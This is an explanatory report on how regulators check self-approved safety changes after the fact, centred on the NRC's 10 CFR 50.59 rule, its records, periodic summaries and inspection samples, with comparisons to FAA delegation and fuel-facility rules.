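# After-the-fact regulatory oversight of self-approved safety changes

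## What it means to approve one's own safety change and be checked later

In several licensed industries, a firm may change its equipment or procedures without asking the safety regulator first if it applies certain legal tests and concludes that the change needs no approval. The regulator checks some of those conclusions afterwards. American nuclear plants have worked under such a rule since 1962. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, and its internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes a simple case in *Audit of NRC’s Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59, “Changes, tests and experiments”* (2016).

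Staff at one plant proposed installing a flood outlet device to reduce a flood hazard. The device would affect equipment that shuts the reactor down safely, so they judged that the NRC's rule on plant changes could apply. They prepared a modification package, put it through the rule's short first check, and concluded that the device did not need the longer written analysis that some changes require. The plant did not need the NRC's permission at any stage, but NRC inspectors later read the records of the first check and agreed with its conclusion.

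The device is an example of a self-approved change, which a firm makes without the regulator's prior approval, either because it has decided that none is needed or because it has approved the change under delegated authority. The plant's recorded decision that the device needed no approval is a change determination. The inspectors carried out an after-the-fact review, in which a regulator or auditor checks a change determination when the change may already be in effect. They concluded only that the staff had sorted the change correctly, not that the device was good protection against floods.

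Other arrangements put the check earlier. Under prior approval, the firm applies to the regulator, and the change cannot take effect until the regulator agrees. For a nuclear plant, this means an amendment to its licence. Under notice with a waiting period, the firm announces the change and may go ahead after a fixed time unless the regulator objects. US drug makers, for example, file certain manufacturing changes with the Food and Drug Administration and may ship the product 30 days later if the agency does not object. After-the-fact review gives the regulator no chance to object before the change takes effect. By the time an inspector disagrees, the changed equipment may have been running for a year, and the remedy then has to include undoing or repairing something. The firm still has more obligations than one with no oversight, since it has to write its reasons down, keep them, and show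 them to an inspector who asks.

Some parts of a project may need prior approval while others do not. When the NRC rewrote its rule in 1999, some commenters asked whether a plant could install and test new equipment while waiting for permission to use it. The agency agreed, provided that the installation and testing did not themselves need approval. The plant would bear the risk that the NRC would refuse permission, in which case the plant would have to rework the equipment or go without the expected benefit.

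### How a nuclear plant decides under 10 CFR 50.59

The rule is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.59. It applies to the holder of an operating licence, the licensee, whose staff work through four steps:

1. **Applicability review.** Staff ask whether the change would alter the plant's technical specifications, which form part of the licence, and whether some other regulation already governs it. A change to the technical specifications always needs an amendment.
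2. **Screening.** Staff ask whether the change would adversely affect the design function of any of the plant's systems, structures or components. If it would not, the change "screens out" and they record why, in more or less detail according to its importance for safety.
3. **Evaluation.** For a change that does not screen out, staff write an analysis against eight criteria.
4. **Documentation and reporting.** The licensee keeps the records and sends the NRC a change summary at least every 24 months.

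The review of the flood outlet device stopped at the second step. If it had gone to the third, staff would have used the eight criteria in *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule in the eCFR. A licensee must get an amendment before making a change that meets any of these criteria. Four cover "more than minimal" increases in the frequency of an accident the plant has already analysed, in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction, and in the consequences of either event. Two cover the possibility of an accident of a different type from any analysed before and of a malfunction with a different result. Another covers any change that would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel. The last covers departures from the calculation methods behind the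 plant's safety case, though a licensee may alter part of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or switch to another method that the NRC has approved for that use.

For all eight criteria, the licensee compares the change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyzes the accidents it has to withstand. The licensee uses the current version of the report, including revisions that followed from its own earlier evaluations. A small increase in risk that a licensee accepted last year can therefore be part of the baseline for this year's change.

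The licensee decides whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must review a change beforehand, and people have often mistaken this for deciding whether the change is safe. Until 1999 the rule called a change that needed approval an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that gave the rule most of its present wording, dropped the term because it had caused this confusion. The agency explained that the evaluation is meant to identify changes that might affect the basis on which it licensed the plant, so that it can confirm they are safe before the licensee makes them. A licensee may therefore need a license amendment for a new pump even when its engineers are quite sure the pump is safe.

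The 1999 revision also gave licensees more room to make changes without approval. Under the old wording, a change needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", which on its face covered any increase. The revision raised that threshold to increases that were "more than minimal". Most commenters on the draft definition of "change" wanted a way to set aside changes that would not affect design functions, and some warned that even trivial additions to a plant would otherwise need a full evaluation. The final definition, which is the basis for screening, covers only changes that affect a design function, the way staff perform or control it, or an analysis showing that the plant will work as intended.

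NRC staff told the Inspector General's auditors that the industry guidance on the rule, which the NRC endorses, does not clearly define "more than minimal." One inspector with over ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what it meant. The NRC branch in charge of the process disagreed and said the guidance was the best in existence.

In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, to let licensees apply the criteria on accident frequency and equipment malfunction by calculating how much a change would raise the expected frequencies of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. The risk model would have to cover the change fully and be one the NRC had accepted in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve the plant's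 safety margins and its defence in depth (successive layers of protection). Licensees could still use engineering judgement instead of the calculation.

The same proposal would loosen the criterion on calculation methods. In 1999 the NRC meant to allow "only a small degree of flexibility" where a new method gave less cautious results. It now argues that computer modelling has improved so much that the amendment requirement discourages plants from adopting better tools. Under the proposal, a licensee could change its methods without an amendment if the NRC had first approved its programme for testing models and measuring their uncertainty. The NRC would review how the licensee decides that a model is credible, instead of reviewing every new model itself. This would place considerably more trust in the licensee, though the NRC would still have to approve the programme separately for each method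 it covers.

None of this was in force by late October 2026. Comments on the proposal were due by 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the executive order behind the proposal.

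### How a company approves changes for the FAA

Aviation works differently, because the firm's own employees can grant the approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve aircraft designs and many of the changes manufacturers make to them, but US law allows it to delegate much of this work to qualified private people and organisations. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a company such as an aircraft manufacturer runs a unit of its own staff. A unit member who finds that a redesigned part meets the airworthiness standards can approve it as the FAA's representative while remaining on the company's payroll. The FAA sets the limits of each company's authority and supervises the unit.

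In law, a nuclear licensee decides that a change needs no approval, and none is given, whereas a unit member decides that a design complies with the standards and issues an approval that carries the FAA's authority. If the licensee was wrong, it has made a change without the required licence amendment, which is a violation even if the equipment works perfectly. If the unit member was wrong, the FAA has to deal with an official approval that was wrongly issued in its name.

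This affects what a later reviewer needs to examine. An NRC inspector can compare a change determination with the criteria and the safety analysis report, largely on paper. Someone reviewing a unit member's approval has to check whether the part complies and whether the unit member was free to refuse it, since the member's employer wanted it approved.

### Why regulators allow it

The main reason for letting licensees approve their own changes is the number of changes. NRC staff estimated in 2015 that licensees carry out about 475 screenings a year for each operating reactor unit, which lead to about 5 evaluations. Nationally, this came to roughly 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. If each required an NRC decision, the agency would have to make nearly 200 decisions every working day, mostly about changes with no adverse effect on any design function.

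Licensees ask the NRC's permission for very few changes. By the same estimate, which the NRC Office of the Inspector General cites, the 50.59 criteria alone lead to about one licence amendment per site every ten years. Over those ten years, a single-reactor site would complete about 4,750 screenings and 50 evaluations.

Nearly all the sorting thus happens at screening, where the licensee does the least analysis. If its staff wrongly screen out a change, nobody applies the eight criteria to it, and the mistake stays in the files unless an inspector happens to pick that record. The estimates don't show how often this happens. Amendments would be rare if most changes at a plant are minor, which is very likely true, but they would also be rare if licensees tended to give themselves the benefit of the doubt. Someone has to read the determinations to tell these explanations apart.

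The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a legal reason. The Atomic Energy Act, which governs reactor licensing, requires a license amendment for significant changes, and the commission holds that it has wide discretion to define by rule what counts as significant. It has done so in Section 50.59. The FAA's reasons are more practical. It does not have enough engineers to check every design detail, and the people who know a design best usually work for the company that produced it.

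### The parts of the oversight

A regulator that no longer approves changes in advance still has five means of oversight. The firm must record each change determination and its reasons. It may also have to send the regulator a periodic change summary. Inspectors review an inspection sample, a subset of the determinations. At nuclear plants, staff from the NRC's regional offices do most of this, and the inspectors stationed at each plant look at some modifications every year. The regulator can also audit the organisation that makes the decisions to check whether its people are competent and free from pressure. The FAA relies heavily on such audits to supervise ODA units. Finally, the regulator can sanction a firm that decided wrongly or failed to do the analysis. The other four means depend most on the record, because inspectors can only sample decisions that were written down.

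AI developers also make changes of this kind to their safety frameworks, the published documents that describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Each developer revises its own framework, so it is the first to judge whether a revision is acceptable.

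## The written record of each decision

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors could check the decision on the flood outlet device only because the plant's staff had written down why it needed no full evaluation. Paragraph (d)(1) of 10 CFR 50.59 requires licensees to keep records of the changes, tests and experiments they carry out under the rule, including a written evaluation that gives "the bases for the determination" that no amendment was necessary. The NRC receives only a short summary of each evaluation, so anyone who wants to test the reasoning has to read the full record.

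A bare statement that none of the eight criteria applies does not give the bases for that conclusion. In an example that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published with the 1999 rule, a plant's safety analysis report states that engineers assumed a damping value of 0.5 per cent when they calculated earthquake stresses in safety-related piping. (Damping measures how quickly a vibration dies away.) The licensee wants to repeat the calculation with 2 per cent, which would lower the calculated stresses and make the pipes appear to have more strength in reserve, although the pipes themselves have not changed. The agency concluded that the licensee would need approval, because it was altering part of a calculation method and the new results were less conservative. A reviewer could easily spot the problem if the record gave both damping values, but would have no reason to look further if it stated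 only, and accurately, that the piping still met its stress limits.

Two changes made for different reasons can also produce similar results, so a reviewer who sees only the new result cannot tell which change the licensee made. Suppose an accident analysis allows for an instrument's measurement error. If the licensee drops the allowance, it has changed its method and needs approval. If it installs a different instrument and uses that instrument's error instead, it has changed an input, and only the other seven criteria apply.

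Licensees must also decide how much a single evaluation covers. Some commenters on the 1999 rule wanted to evaluate interdependent changes together, for instance when a modified system works only if other systems change too. The agency worried that the good effects of one change could offset the bad effects of another, allowing the set to pass as a whole. It accepted many of the commenters' ideas and left the details to guidance. A reviewer can judge a combined evaluation only if staff have listed the separate changes in it.

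### How long licensees keep the records

Under paragraph (d)(3), a licensee must keep the record of a change to the plant until its operating licence or renewed licence ends, whichever is later. If the plant runs for its original 40-year licence and one 20-year renewal, the licensee must keep the record of a first-year modification for about 60 years. That could become 80 years under the NRC's July 2026 proposal to let renewed licences run for up to 40 years, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

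Licensees must keep records of procedure changes, tests and experiments for only five years. This seems reasonable for a test, which is over once staff have run it. But a procedure may stay in use for decades after the licensee has lawfully thrown away the record of why it was changed. Ten years after a change, a reviewer can still judge whether the procedure is acceptable, but probably not whether staff had good grounds for changing it without approval.

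### The short record of a change that screens out

Roughly 99 per cent of change determinations end at screening and do not require a written evaluation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in 1999 that paragraph (d)(1), which sets that requirement, applies only to changes that need evaluation against the criteria.

The basis for recording a screening is the industry guidance NEI 96-07, which most licensees use for their procedures, according to the NRC. The level of detail depends on how important the change is to safety. A new sign in a corridor might get one line, while a change near shutdown equipment should get a proper explanation.

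Screening exists partly to save licensees this kind of work. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, argued that a change with no effect on design functions could never meet the criteria for prior approval, so licensees should not spend resources on performing, documenting and reporting an evaluation of it. This argument is sound for changes that staff have sorted correctly. But the licensee's own view of a change's importance also determines how much its staff write about it. Engineers who underrate a change are likely to screen it out and say little about it, so reviewers have the least evidence in the cases where they most need it.

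In the draft guide *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, ‘Changes, Tests, and Experiments’* (2000), NRC staff wrote that the industry document could give better direction on how much detail to record, particularly for the criteria on radiation barriers and calculation methods. They also proposed that a change should require an evaluation, not just a screening, if it takes an engineering assessment or a revised analysis to find out whether an effect is adverse.

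That limit gives a reviewer a simple test. If a screening relies on a new calculation, the change probably went through the wrong process. But the test works only if the record is detailed enough to show whether a calculation was used. A one-line screening will pass even if someone did a calculation and left it out.

### Keeping the baseline current

A reviewer also has to know what the plant looked like when staff made the decision, and can use the safety analysis report for this. Section 50.71(e), in the eCFR's *Maintenance of records, making of reports*, requires licensees to update the report. Power reactor licensees file revisions either every year or six months after each refuelling outage, with no more than 24 months between updates. They send replacement pages and a list of the pages now current. Each replacement page has a date or change number and a mark beside the altered text,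 such as a bold line in the margin. A company officer certifies that the update accurately presents the changes since the last one, or that there were none.

These marks let someone examining a 2019 decision in 2026 see which pages have changed since and find the old wording in earlier filings. Otherwise, the reviewer might compare the decision with a description of the plant written after the decision was made.

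The filed report always lags behind changes to the plant. An update needs to include only changes made at least six months before its filing date, so a change made just after that cut-off can go unreported for almost 30 months. Because the NRC wanted staff to judge each change against the plant as it exists, the baseline in paragraph (c)(3) of 50.59 includes revisions that the licensee has not yet filed. The reviewer therefore needs both the filed version and the evaluations that came after it.

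The order of revisions matters too. In 1999 the agency described how a licensee could get around the rule if it could freely change its calculations. The licensee could revise an analysis, update the report, and later find that a modification needed no approval because the plant still satisfied the revised analysis. Changes to methods now need their own determination. If both documents are dated, a reviewer can see that the new analysis came shortly before the modification it made possible, but not whether anyone planned it that way.

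Even an up-to-date report omits details. Pietrangelo (1999), NEI's licensing director, sent the NRC a table of the agency's comments on a draft of NEI 96-07 and the industry's responses. The draft allowed staff to screen out a change to a calculation method if the change did not affect the report's description of that method. The NRC rejected this because those descriptions are generally not comprehensive. NEI then revised the text so that a method counts as described even if the report only identifies it as the one used for a specific analysis.

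The updates also do little to show how small changes add up. The NRC was concerned about the cumulative effect of many minimal increases, so it had proposed that licensees describe how each change affected the probability and consequences of accidents. Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary, and the agency dropped the proposal. A reviewer can therefore learn the plant's current state from the report, but would have to go back through the individual evaluations to estimate how much the plant's risk has changed over ten years.

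### What ODA holders must keep

Aviation approval records have to show who gave each approval and on what data. The FAA's regulations on delegated authority, *Representatives of the Administrator*, set out the record-keeping duties in 14 CFR 183.61. When a unit member issues an approval in support of a design project, the company must keep the application, the technical data and the records documenting the member's approval or determination of compliance for as long as its authorization lasts. It must keep records for airworthiness certificates and approvals outside such projects for two years.

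The company must also keep the names, responsibilities, qualifications and example signatures of its unit members, their training records, and every past version of its procedures manual. An FAA reviewer can therefore check whether the person who signed an approval had the authority to do so, and which procedures applied that day. The company keeps its internal audits for five years, along with any reported service difficulties with the items its members approved. These last records have no counterpart in 50.59(d), and they let a reviewer compare a decision with how the part later performed.

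Under 14 CFR 183.59, the FAA may inspect the company's facilities, products, procedures and records at any time and for any reason. If the company gives up or loses its authorization, it must hand over all the records. The FAA has good reason to want them, since aircraft may fly with the approved parts for many years. But section 183.61 does not expressly require unit members to explain their reasoning, so a file of test data and a signed form might satisfy it.

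### Three cases that strain the record

A maintenance crew might fit a pump with new bearings that slightly reduce its capacity, and nobody would screen the work because everyone saw it as routine maintenance and not as a change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used pump bearings as an example in 1999. The safety analysis report may not mention the bearings, but it describes what the pump has to do, so a change to them still calls for a check. Maintenance can turn into a change in other ways. The NRC told NEI that licensees could not add new loads to a safety-related electrical supply and call it maintenance. It also considered equipment left out of service for a long time much the same as removed equipment. The NRC draft guide would have required a 50.59 review for temporary alterations supporting maintenance if staff expected them to last more than 90 days with the reactor at power.

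A reviewer who reads only the 50.59 file will find no record of the bearings. Comparing maintenance work orders with the list of screenings could reveal the omission, and so could comparing the plant with its safety analysis report. The NRC calls a mismatch between the plant and the report a "de facto" change and sometimes cites it as a violation of 50.59. But this comparison can only reveal changes to what the report describes. An inspector might notice that the pump delivers less water than it should, but would not notice the bearings at all if the pump had not been tested recently.

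Another problem is that an evaluation may be written after the decision it is meant to support. Suppose a project manager decides in March that a modification needs no approval, the crew installs it in April, and an engineer writes the evaluation in May. Accurate dates would show this, and even a false date may not hide it if the evaluation cites a calculation from May or a page of the safety analysis report that did not exist in March. If the engineer instead writes the evaluation in late March, after the manager's decision but before the installation, the dates will look normal. A reviewer can then check whether the argument is sound, but is unlikely to learn from the records that the engineer had no real freedom to reach a different conclusion.

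Some late records are legitimate. When a licensee discovers a de facto change, the change has already been made, so the licensee cannot get prior approval for it. In these cases, the NRC treats the proposed change as a revision of the safety analysis report to match the plant as found, and the licensee must get any approval that 50.59 requires before closing the issue. The evaluation should carry its true date and explain when and how staff found the mismatch.

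The last case is a record that reads, in full, "This change does not adversely affect any design function." A reviewer will notice immediately that it gives no reasons. Omitting them breaches paragraph (d)(1) in an evaluation, but may only be poor practice in a screening. The reviewer can redo the analysis to check the conclusion, which takes time and sometimes a specialist, but cannot recover how staff reached it. The industry guidance gives the example of extra heat load on a heat exchanger that has no safety role of its own, which can leave a shared cooling system less able to cool safety equipment. If a one-line record for such a change turns out to be correct, the engineer may have traced that connection and found it harmless, or may never have thought of it and could miss a similar one in the next change they screen.

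### What makes a record reviewable

Four properties would let a reviewer catch most of the detectable errors in these cases. The nuclear and aviation rules secure them unevenly.

| Property | What a reviewer can check | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Dated before the change | Whether the decision came before the work | 50.59 requires any amendment before the change, but does not mention a date on the evaluation |
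| Tied to a baseline version | Whether staff compared the change with the plant or procedures of that day | 50.59(c)(3) and 50.71(e) for plants; past versions of the procedures manual for ODA holders |
| Reasoned against stated criteria | Whether the conclusion follows | 50.59(d)(1) for evaluations; only guidance for screenings |
| Signed by a named person | Who decided, and with what authority | 50.71(d)(1) preserves signatures on records; ODA holders keep example signatures |

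Of the items in each record, the reasons take the most work to write, and a firm that makes hundreds of determinations a year will want to limit how often it gives them. A date and a version number take seconds to add, and a public version history could supply the baseline for an AI developer's safety framework. Dates are less useful if someone can alter them unnoticed, and the eCFR text requires nuclear licensees to maintain "adequate safeguards against tampering with, and loss of records".

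A signature also identifies an engineer the reviewer can question. When the written reasons lack detail, interviewing that engineer may be the only way to learn what staff considered, and the interview has to take place while the engineer still works there and remembers the change. A record that must by law be kept for 60 years will still exist decades after such an interview is possible.

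## Periodic summaries sent to the regulator

The licensee keeps the full record of each change and sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a much shorter report. Under 10 CFR 50.59(d)(2), the report must briefly describe the licensee's self-approved changes, tests and experiments and summarise the evaluation of each one. Licensees must file a report at least every 24 months. For a combined licence, which authorises both construction and operation, reports are due at least every six months between the date of the licence application and the NRC finding that allows the plant to operate. The shorter interval suits a plant under construction, because its design is still changing and the NRC has not yet decided whether it can start up.

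The reports generally leave out screened-out changes. The wording of (d)(2) is slightly ambiguous because it refers to "any changes", and the rule's definition of a change includes a modification that improves a design function, even though staff can screen it out. But a screened-out change has no written evaluation to summarise, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General describes the reports as summaries of evaluations. By the NRC staff's 2015 estimate, a reactor unit completes about 950 screenings in the two years between reports. About 10 of them lead to evaluations, so the unit's report would have about 10 entries.

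The report can also come long after the change. If a licensee makes a change the day after it files, the NRC may not learn of it from these reports for two years. By then the licensee may have used the changed plant as the baseline for several later evaluations.

### What an entry can leave out

Suppose a licensee replaces some pressure instruments and files this entry: "Staff installed a newer model of pressure instrument and revised the accident analysis to match. The results remain within limits, and the change meets none of the eight criteria."

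The entry identifies which equipment changed and states that an accident analysis changed with it and that staff concluded after a full evaluation that they needed no amendment. However, "to match" could mean either that staff used the new instrument's measurement error, which only changes an input, or that they dropped the allowance for error altogether, which would have needed approval. The entry also omits how close the new results are to the limits and whether staff finished the evaluation before the crew installed the instruments.

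One more sentence giving the old and new error figures and the source of the new one would settle the main question, but (d)(2) does not require it. The rule sets no format or minimum content for a summary, so its value depends on how much the licensee chooses to include. Even a thin entry can help an NRC inspector, who can ask for the full evaluation if the entry looks odd. Members of the public have no such right under 50.59, so the entry may be all they can see.

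### Fuel facilities and the new Part 53

Facilities that process nuclear material for fuel have their own rule on self-approved changes, 10 CFR 70.72. In the version on FindLaw, current as of January 2025, the licensee must evaluate every change before making it, with no short screening to exempt some, and decide whether it needs a license amendment. Among other things, the licensee must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and, if it is temporary, how long it may last.

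The annual filing is less demanding. Within 30 days of the end of each calendar year, the licensee sends the NRC a brief summary of all changes to its required safety records that did not need approval. It does not have to summarise its reasons, which are recorded in written evaluations kept at the site. If a change affected the summary of the facility's integrated safety analysis (its study of possible accidents and the safeguards against them), the licensee must also send revised pages by the same deadline. These filings may therefore cover a wider range of changes than 50.59 reports, but with less explanation. They also report changes sooner, within about 13 months for a change made on 1 January and within two months for one made in December.

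Part 53 is a licensing framework, intended mainly for advanced reactors, that the NRC published in March 2026. Its criteria for self-approval rely more on calculated risk than those of 50.59, but its reporting duty is nearly identical. Section 53.1550, as reproduced online in CustomsMobile's *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, sets the same reporting intervals and also requires licensees to summarise each evaluation.

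| | Existing power reactors: 50.59(d)(2) | Fuel facilities: 70.72(d) | Part 53 reactors: 53.1550(c)(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the licensee describes | Changes, tests and experiments | All changes to required safety records | Changes, and departures from a certified design |
| Reasons in the filing | Summary of each evaluation | None required | Summary of each evaluation |
| When it is due | At most 24 months apart; 6 months under a combined licence before operation | Within 30 days of the end of the year | At most 24 months apart; 6 months under a combined licence before operation |

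Part 53 licensees must also update their safety analysis reports at least every 24 months. The eCFR's *Updating Final Safety Analysis Reports* requires these updates to reflect any revisions to the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various accidents are and how bad they would be. A reader who compares successive updates may therefore see small changes add up in the plant's estimated risk, but not how much each one contributed.

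### The end of headquarters review

Until 2016, staff in the NRC's headquarters licensing division received and reviewed the 50.59 reports. They were to stop that October as a result of Project AIM, an internal reassessment of what work the agency should do. The commissioners approved the staff's recommendation to drop the reviews but kept the filing requirement.

Headquarters staff told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the regional offices would take over reviewing the reports, but regional staff had heard nothing official about it. Managers in the reactor office then told the auditors that the agency would no longer review the reports at all, because inspections would provide adequate oversight of how licensees used the rule. The auditors treated the episode as an example of poor communication and recommended better coordination. They did not ask the agency to resume the reviews.

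The managers reasonably argued that inspections go deeper than summaries. Inspectors can read the full evaluation, question the engineer and look at screenings, while a headquarters reviewer had only a one-paragraph summary. The audit also does not mention any error that headquarters staff caught by reading the reports. If staff found almost nothing in years of reading, the agency lost little by stopping.

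But inspectors read only a sample, while a review of the reports covered every evaluation that licensees summarised, however briefly. The 2015 estimates imply only roughly 500 evaluations a year nationwide, or about two per working day. One person could probably have skimmed them all and passed the unusual ones to the regions.

The managers' answer also depends on the amount of inspection. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* describes a staff proposal that, together with changes already approved, would cut annualised inspection hours from 2,018 to 1,245. Those hours cover much more than 50.59, and the proposal would move some of them between procedures, so the time inspectors spend on change determinations may not fall in proportion.

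### Why file a report that headquarters does not review?

Public access is probably the best reason for the reports. The NRC normally puts them in its online document library, where residents near a plant, journalists and advocacy groups can look for patterns as well as individual mistakes. If one plant reported 3 evaluations in two years while a similar plant reported 25, they could ask why. The first plant may have made fewer significant changes, or its staff may be screening out changes that deserve an evaluation. An outsider couldn't tell which from the reports, but would find it hard to raise the question without them.

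A summary can also help inspectors choose which evaluations to read before they visit. It is less useful for choosing screenings because it omits them. Inspectors can ask the plant for a complete and more recent list anyway.

A filed summary also gives the NRC a dated copy of the licensee's account that the licensee cannot quietly revise. If an inspector later finds that the full evaluation contradicts it, the NRC may be able to act on the false statement as well as on the bad decision. According to the Inspector General's office, the agency's examples of violations that are more than minor include failing to provide complete and accurate information. The summary is useful as evidence even if nobody reads it when it arrives. Vague entries are less useful because a statement such as "the results remain within limits" is very hard to prove false. Paragraph (d)(2) also does not require an officer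 to certify the report, although an officer must certify updates to the safety analysis report.

NRC staff have defended similar reports for related reasons. The NRC's *Retrospective Review of Administrative Requirements* (2021) covers the agency's search for outdated paperwork requirements. Licensees can make some changes to their emergency plans without prior approval but must report each one within 30 days. NEI wanted licensees to keep these changes on file instead of submitting them. The staff disagreed because they needed a current version of the plan to prepare inspections, respond to events and answer inquiries. They also rejected a proposal to stop submitting annual reports on radioactive releases, citing high public interest.

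The argument about emergency plans applies only partly to change summaries. An NRC employee who needs to know a plant's current configuration would look at the updated safety analysis report, not at several years of summaries. The summaries add the licensee's reasons for thinking that its changes needed no approval. The public interest argument could apply to the summaries too, but the staff made that argument about radioactive releases, which matter to far more people than an accident analysis for pressure instruments.

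In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, says it wants the NRC to abolish many reporting duties, including 50.59(d)(2) and the matching duty for spent fuel storage in 72.48(d)(2). NEI argues that such reports take a lot of administrative work, do not improve safety and often repeat information the agency already has. It adds that resident inspectors "maintain full awareness of plant activities", and that the public can have the transparency it needs without the reports.

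Some of these arguments apply poorly to the change summary. NEI's most concrete complaint is that reporting non-emergency events takes up operators' time, but the summary is due every two years, and engineering or licensing staff can write it from evaluations they already have. Ten short entries take little work compared with 950 screenings. The remark about resident inspectors is also hard to accept as a description of 50.59 oversight, since one or two inspectors could not know the reasoning behind hundreds of determinations a year.

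NEI argues more convincingly that the information is already available to the agency. If headquarters does not review the reports and inspectors can get better information at the plant, the NRC itself gains very little from them. NEI does not raise the risk that people who see regular reports in a regulator's files may assume the regulator has checked them. A licensee that knows otherwise also has less reason to write them carefully. Abolishing the duty would at least make the lack of review obvious. An easier remedy would be for the NRC to state on its website that it does not routinely review the reports, and to have someone compare a few each year with the full evaluations.

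### Attempts to change the duty

The change summary was a plausible candidate for removal under the NRC's criteria for outdated paperwork. The NRC looked for recurring reports that it had not consulted in its operations or policy work for three years, and for reports that licensees could keep as records instead. By 2021, more than four years had passed since headquarters review was due to end. But a report would not meet the first criterion if inspectors had used it to plan their visits, and meeting a criterion only made a reporting requirement eligible for change by rulemaking.

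That rulemaking has made almost no progress. The staff considered 100 comments and planned to pursue 44 of them. NEI complains that the agency took four years to produce a modest set of recommendations. In February 2026, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) still listed "Revision of Administrative Requirements" with no date for any stage of the work.

The rule still required these reports in July 2026, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed its two changes to 50.59, on risk calculations and on methods. The NRC's summary of the proposal mentions no change to the reports. Its *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting in August, gave December 2026 as the estimated date for the final rule.

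Under the proposal, licensees that justify a change with a calculated increase in risk could include the figure in the summary, and readers could then add up the increases over several years. The objection to such reporting in 1999 was the burden, but these licensees would already have the figure. Publishing it would apparently remain the licensee's choice.

Two other proposals deal with reporting more directly. For fuel facilities, Power Magazine describes a 2026 proposal that would reduce some reporting requirements and lengthen some deadlines. The proposal also asks for comments on the change-control process in Part 70, which includes 70.72. For reactors, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September that the NRC wanted to reduce routine reporting and record-keeping and revise the rules on non-emergency event reports, which NEI has also targeted. The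 article does not specify which routine reports would be cut. If the NRC grants NEI's request to abolish the 50.59 summary, it would most likely do so in this reactor proposal. It would then have to decide whether to remove the matching requirement from Part 53, which it adopted only in March.

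## Checking a sample of decisions

Since headquarters stopped reading the change summaries, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has depended on inspectors who visit the plants and read some change determinations in full. Until the end of 2022, they worked mainly under inspection procedure 71111.17T. Under the version that took effect in January 2017, the NRC's *Evaluations of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2016), engineering specialists inspected each site every three years and reviewed 18 to 37 determinations. They could close the inspection after reading 18. The NRC expected the work to take 86 to 106 hours.

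### How inspectors chose and read the records

Inspectors began with the plant's own list of changes since the last inspection. Titles alone gave little idea of how complicated a change was, so they requested the documents for likely entries and then narrowed the selection. They looked for changes that mattered to safety, were complex, or involved equipment with a large effect on the plant's estimated risk. The inspectors stationed at the plant and the plant's project manager at headquarters could suggest others. The procedure also encouraged the team to consider temporary modifications and decisions about equipment in degraded condition.

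Inspectors read evaluations to check whether the plant could make the change without a licence amendment, and screenings to check whether staff had been right not to do an evaluation. They also looked for unresolved safety problems and checked whether the plant was catching its own 50.59 mistakes and entering them in its corrective action programme, which it uses to log and fix problems.

An earlier version, the NRC's *Evaluations of Changes, Tests, or Experiments* (2006), gives examples of changes worth choosing. One is a change that makes a containment isolation valve close more slowly than the safety analysis assumes. These valves close off pipes leading out of the reactor's containment. An inspector who found a screening for such a change would compare the new closing time with the one in the safety analysis report. If the new time was longer, more radioactivity might escape in an accident,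 and the plant should have written an evaluation.

The 2006 procedure also required inspectors, who came every two years, to read at least 15 determinations at a site with one reactor, 18 at a site with two and 21 at a site with three. At least 5, 6 or 7 of these, respectively, had to be full evaluations. The 2016 version only suggested a mix of 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 screenings or applicability reviews, so a team could reach its minimum of 18 without reading any evaluations.

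Under the quota, inspectors at a single-reactor site would have read about half of the evaluations and 1 per cent of the screenings, at the rates NRC staff estimated in 2015. This concentrated inspection on the decisions that the plant's own engineers had already examined most closely, although a mistake in an evaluation is likely to matter more. The later version let the team decide the balance between the two. It also allowed about five hours for each determination at the minimum sample, compared with about two in 2006.

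### Results from 2013 to 2017

The NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) gives five years of results for 71111.17T. The last column below compares the samples with the roughly 49,000 determinations that licensees make each year.

| Year | Samples | Findings | Findings per sample | Hours | Hours per sample | Share of yearly determinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
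| 2013 | 797 | 22 | 2.8% | 4,879 | 6.1 | 1.6% |
| 2014 | 658 | 11 | 1.7% | 3,927 | 6.0 | 1.3% |
| 2015 | 680 | 29 | 4.3% | 4,362 | 6.4 | 1.4% |
| 2016 | 780 | 26 | 3.3% | 4,559 | 5.8 | 1.6% |
| 2017 | 461 | 6 | 1.3% | 2,022 | 4.4 | 0.9% |

Over the five years, inspectors recorded 94 findings in 3,376 samples, or one finding for every 210 hours of inspection. None rated above the lowest level, which is green on the NRC's colour scale for safety significance and Severity Level IV on its separate scale for violations.

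Inspectors therefore reviewed roughly 1 to 1.6 per cent of a year's determinations. The true share before 2017 was lower because the procedure then also covered permanent plant modifications, so some samples were reviews of modified equipment rather than 50.59 decisions.

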